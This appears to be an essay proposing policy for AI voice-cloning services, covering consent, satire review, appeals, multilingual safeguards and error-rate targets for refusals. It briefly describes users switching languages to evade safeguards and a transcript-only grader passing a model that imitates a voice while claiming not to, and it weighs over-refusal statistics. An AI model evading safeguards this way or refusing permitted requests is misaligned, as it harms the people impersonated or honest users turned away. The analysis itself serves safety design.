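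A museum might want a clone of John F. Kennedy's voice to read the speech he was due to give in Dallas on the day he was killed. The notice should make clear that he never delivered it. OpenAI sees "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures if their estates agree, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice responded to AI versions of her father with "Please stop." The families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin also complained about Sora, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). A reviewer can usually respect a family's wishes without keeping the speech out of the museum, because an actor can read the same words.

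A model should refuse to clone a dead leader's voice to endorse a candidate. His estate may own the right to license his voice, but it doesn't know how he would have voted. Even if nobody is deceived because everyone knows he is dead, the clip would use his authority to support an opinion he never gave, and OpenAI already prohibits fake endorsements. His family can endorse the candidate in their own names.

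A broadcaster might want to dub a minister's interview into English using a clone of her voice. OpenAI lets its models translate some restricted text if the user supplies it, partly because the user already has the content. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cloned voice. Unlike a translated transcript, the dubbed audio sounds like a recording of the minister speaking English, so listeners would take a translator's mistake for her own words. The reviewer should have someone who knows both languages compare the dub with the original. If that takes too long, the broadcaster can use an ordinary voice-over.

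The context rule would let a customer use the earlier description of a hoarse Vermont senator, which fits only one politician, to create a voice for a weather report. This is harmless until the customer saves the voice and gives it a different script. Because a designed voice can be reused, the provider has to decide whether to allow it when the customer creates it. A gravelly voice described without mentioning a senator would suit most honest customers just as well.

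### What the user is told

OpenAI used to prefer single-sentence refusals. Since GPT-5, it has preferred what it calls a safe completion, in which the model briefly explains why it can't do everything the user asked, then helps with the rest. When a user openly states an illegal purpose, a plain refusal is enough. The model should not preach in either case.

*SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against written behaviour rules, compared three models' replies to a request for a phishing message under a false identity. All three refused, but only GPT-4.1's short apology passed under OpenAI's earlier one-sentence rule. The audit failed Claude 3.7's reply, which listed its objections, and Gemini 2's, which called the request unethical. Scolding a fraudster does little harm, but a model may scold a comedian or a speech therapist in the same way.

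These messages would suit the most common cases.

| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
| Request for an impression of a named governor | "I can't copy the governor's voice without her permission. I can read this in another voice." |
| Upload that matches a protected voice | "We need to check this recording before we create a voice. A reviewer will reply by 3 p.m. tomorrow." |
| Script with a false voting date | "I can't record this because the voting date is wrong. Your election office has the correct one." |
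| Satire sent to review | "A reviewer will check this by 6 p.m. You can use another voice in the meantime." |

The message about the upload is deliberately vague, so that it doesn't reveal whose voice is in the recording.

### When the answer is unclear

OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible because a liar will give a good answer. But a provider can ask every customer where a clip will appear, which is a question about the product rather than motives. If a customer chooses "broadcast" and then uses the clip in phone calls, the provider has a clear reason to close the account.

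Uncertainty about motive should count in the user's favour, and uncertainty about consent or delivery should not. The reason is the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an imitation would be harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *C* the cost of turning away an honest user. Withholding the imitation is better when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If *H* is 99 on some common scale, *C* might be 1 for a podcaster who can use another voice, so a 1% risk is enough to justify withholding the clone. For someone who has lost her own voice, *C* might be 50, which raises the threshold to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider that offers a good alternative voice can be cautious without treating people badly, and why it should be less cautious with speech aids.

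Identifiability is the hardest of the five questions. It also matters in lawsuits over commercial use of a person's identity, where FIRE, a US free-speech group, lists it first among the things the person suing must show. For written descriptions, a provider could ask a language model ten times who the description fits, and treat the person as identifiable if at least eight answers agree. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would work badly for local figures who rarely appear in the model's training data.

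Tang and Groh suggest that a model that predicts listeners' judgements could check finished audio for clones that listeners would accept, but their American English benchmark does not cover Slovak politicians or private people.

### Languages

The rules should apply in every language the service supports. OpenAI treats disallowed content the same way when it is translated into another language. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a classification of the risks of synthetic voices, includes people switching languages to evade safeguards. This is easy with voice cloning because a customer can upload an English recording and type a script in Hungarian.

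A provider should therefore publish a list of the languages in which it has tested its script classifier and has reviewers. In any other language it should offer preset voices but no clones of real people, except as speech aids. This is a loss for speakers of smaller languages, but allowing the clones would give their politicians less protection than other politicians get. A provider can allow cloning in more languages by hiring reviewers.

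Working in one language makes the job easier. Saygili and colleagues already label every response from their Turkish system as AI-generated, though they don't yet add a watermark. To use the decision table, they would mainly need a script classifier for Turkish, a list of Turkish public figures and someone to review difficult cases.

### Appeals

Customers whom the provider has blocked and people whose voices someone has copied both need a way to appeal. ElevenLabs explains how to appeal when it notifies a customer of a penalty, and it has a separate form for reporting unauthorised use of a voice. Its policy sets no deadline for either.

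Deadlines for deciding appeals matter most during elections. Four hours would be reasonable for a candidate in the last two weeks of a campaign, and 24 hours for everyone else, including satirists. Someone other than the person who made the original decision should decide the appeal and give a reason. Each reversal should become a new test case, so that the next version of the system doesn't repeat the mistake.

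When someone reports a clone of their voice, the provider should suspend it before investigating, because removing a fake later doesn't undo its effect on people who have already heard it. Clones with verified consent and satire that a reviewer has already approved should stay available during the investigation. Without the exception for satire, a governor running for re-election could report a parody and keep it suspended until after the election.

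### Tests and error targets

OpenAI has shown how to turn written rules into tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the Model Spec. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as following the rule. A second model scores the tested model's reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. The researchers also wrote sample replies, had people label them as good or bad, and checked that the grader's scores matched those labels.

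The pass rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the prompts by importance. The prompts also cover only text, so they don't test the preset-voice rule. A grader that reads transcripts can't detect an imitated voice, so it would pass a model that said it wouldn't impersonate Donald Trump but said so in his voice.

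A voice version would need to check the sound as well as the words. Consent and imitation don't matter when no one is identifiable, which reduces the 48 combinations of answers to 30 distinct cases. Ten prompts per case, each in five languages, would make 1,500 prompts. The most useful prompts would come in pairs that differ in one answer, such as the same script with and without verified consent. If the system treats both the same, the engineers know which component to fix.

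The targets have to limit both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse. Those below would be a reasonable start, though they are judgements and don't come from any study.

| Error | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Delivers a banned script in any voice | 1%, even after ten tries |
| Copies a listed person's voice without consent | 1% |
| Copies anyone else's voice without consent | 3% |
| Refuses or redirects a request that involves no imitation | 0.1% |
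| Turns away the voice's real owner | 1% at first, 0.1% after appeal |
| Rejects legitimate satire or quotation after review | 5% |

The target error rate is strictest for ordinary requests because there are so many of them. If a service handles 10 million a month and wrongly refuses 0.1% of them, that is 10,000 wrongful refusals. If it also receives 1,000 attempts to copy listed voices and misses 1% of them, it produces 10 clones. Providers should publish the number of people affected in each group as well as the rates, because the rates alone would make the larger group look negligible.

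### Does refusal just move the problem?

One objection to refusals is that they inconvenience honest people and barely delay anyone else. A user refused by one company can download an open-weight model and make the same clip at home. This objection has become stronger since 2024 because voice cloning now works in real time on a laptop.

How much refusal achieves depends on how many people give up. If a provider blocks a share *b* of attempts and a share *s* of the blocked users succeed with another tool, the number of fakes falls by

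$$b(1-s)$$

If the provider blocks 90% of attempts to make fakes and four in five blocked users succeed elsewhere, the number of fakes falls by 18%. Nobody has measured the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere (*s*), but it is probably low for people who want to amuse friends and high for foreign intelligence services.

Refusal can also make fakes harder to attribute, a drawback its defenders tend to overlook. Without blocking, 100 attempts would produce 100 fakes, all with the provider's watermark and in its logs. With blocking, the same attempts would produce 82 fakes, 10 that the provider could trace and 72 from other tools that may leave no mark.

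Refusal still seems worthwhile for political clips. In the Biden case, investigators identified the tool and the customer only after the primary. Preventing even a fifth of such calls would probably have helped voters more than tracing all of them a few days later. Many people who make fakes are also not persistent. If ElevenLabs had refused the magician, he might have told his client that it couldn't be done.

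The objection does hold against careless refusals. If blocking an impostor prevents only part of a harm, it justifies less inconvenience to everyone else. This is another reason to set strict targets for limiting wrongful refusals.

### Does refusal suppress satire?

Politicians rarely agree to let people mock them, so a pure consent rule would block most satire of them in cloned voices. Defenders of the rule can reply that comedians satirized politicians for centuries without cloning. A human impressionist needs no permission, and under the decision table a comedian can have a preset voice read a script in the governor's style without review.

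That reply is good but incomplete, because sometimes the humor depends on the voice. A calm, exact copy of a governor's voice explaining why potholes are good for the character is funnier than a stranger reading the same lines. This is why the table lists labelled satire for review rather than refusal.

The reviewer only needs to check that the script contains nothing banned, that a listener who hears all of it would recognise a joke, and that the notice is in the audio itself, at the beginning or the end. The reviewer shouldn't judge whether the sketch is funny or fair. Christopher Kohls's mock Harris advertisement should pass with such a notice, because listeners would recognise that a real candidate wouldn't call herself a diversity hire. A serious-sounding clip of Harris withdrawing from the race should fail even if the title calls it a parody.

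Reviewing satire requests can delay a topical joke until it is stale, and a company that depends on government contracts may be unusually reluctant to approve jokes about the government. This bias would be easier to spot if providers published how many satire requests they approved and rejected, by the party of the politician imitated. A provider that can't afford reviewers should offer another voice for these requests and say that it doesn't support satirical clones, so that comedians can go elsewhere before writing a sketch.
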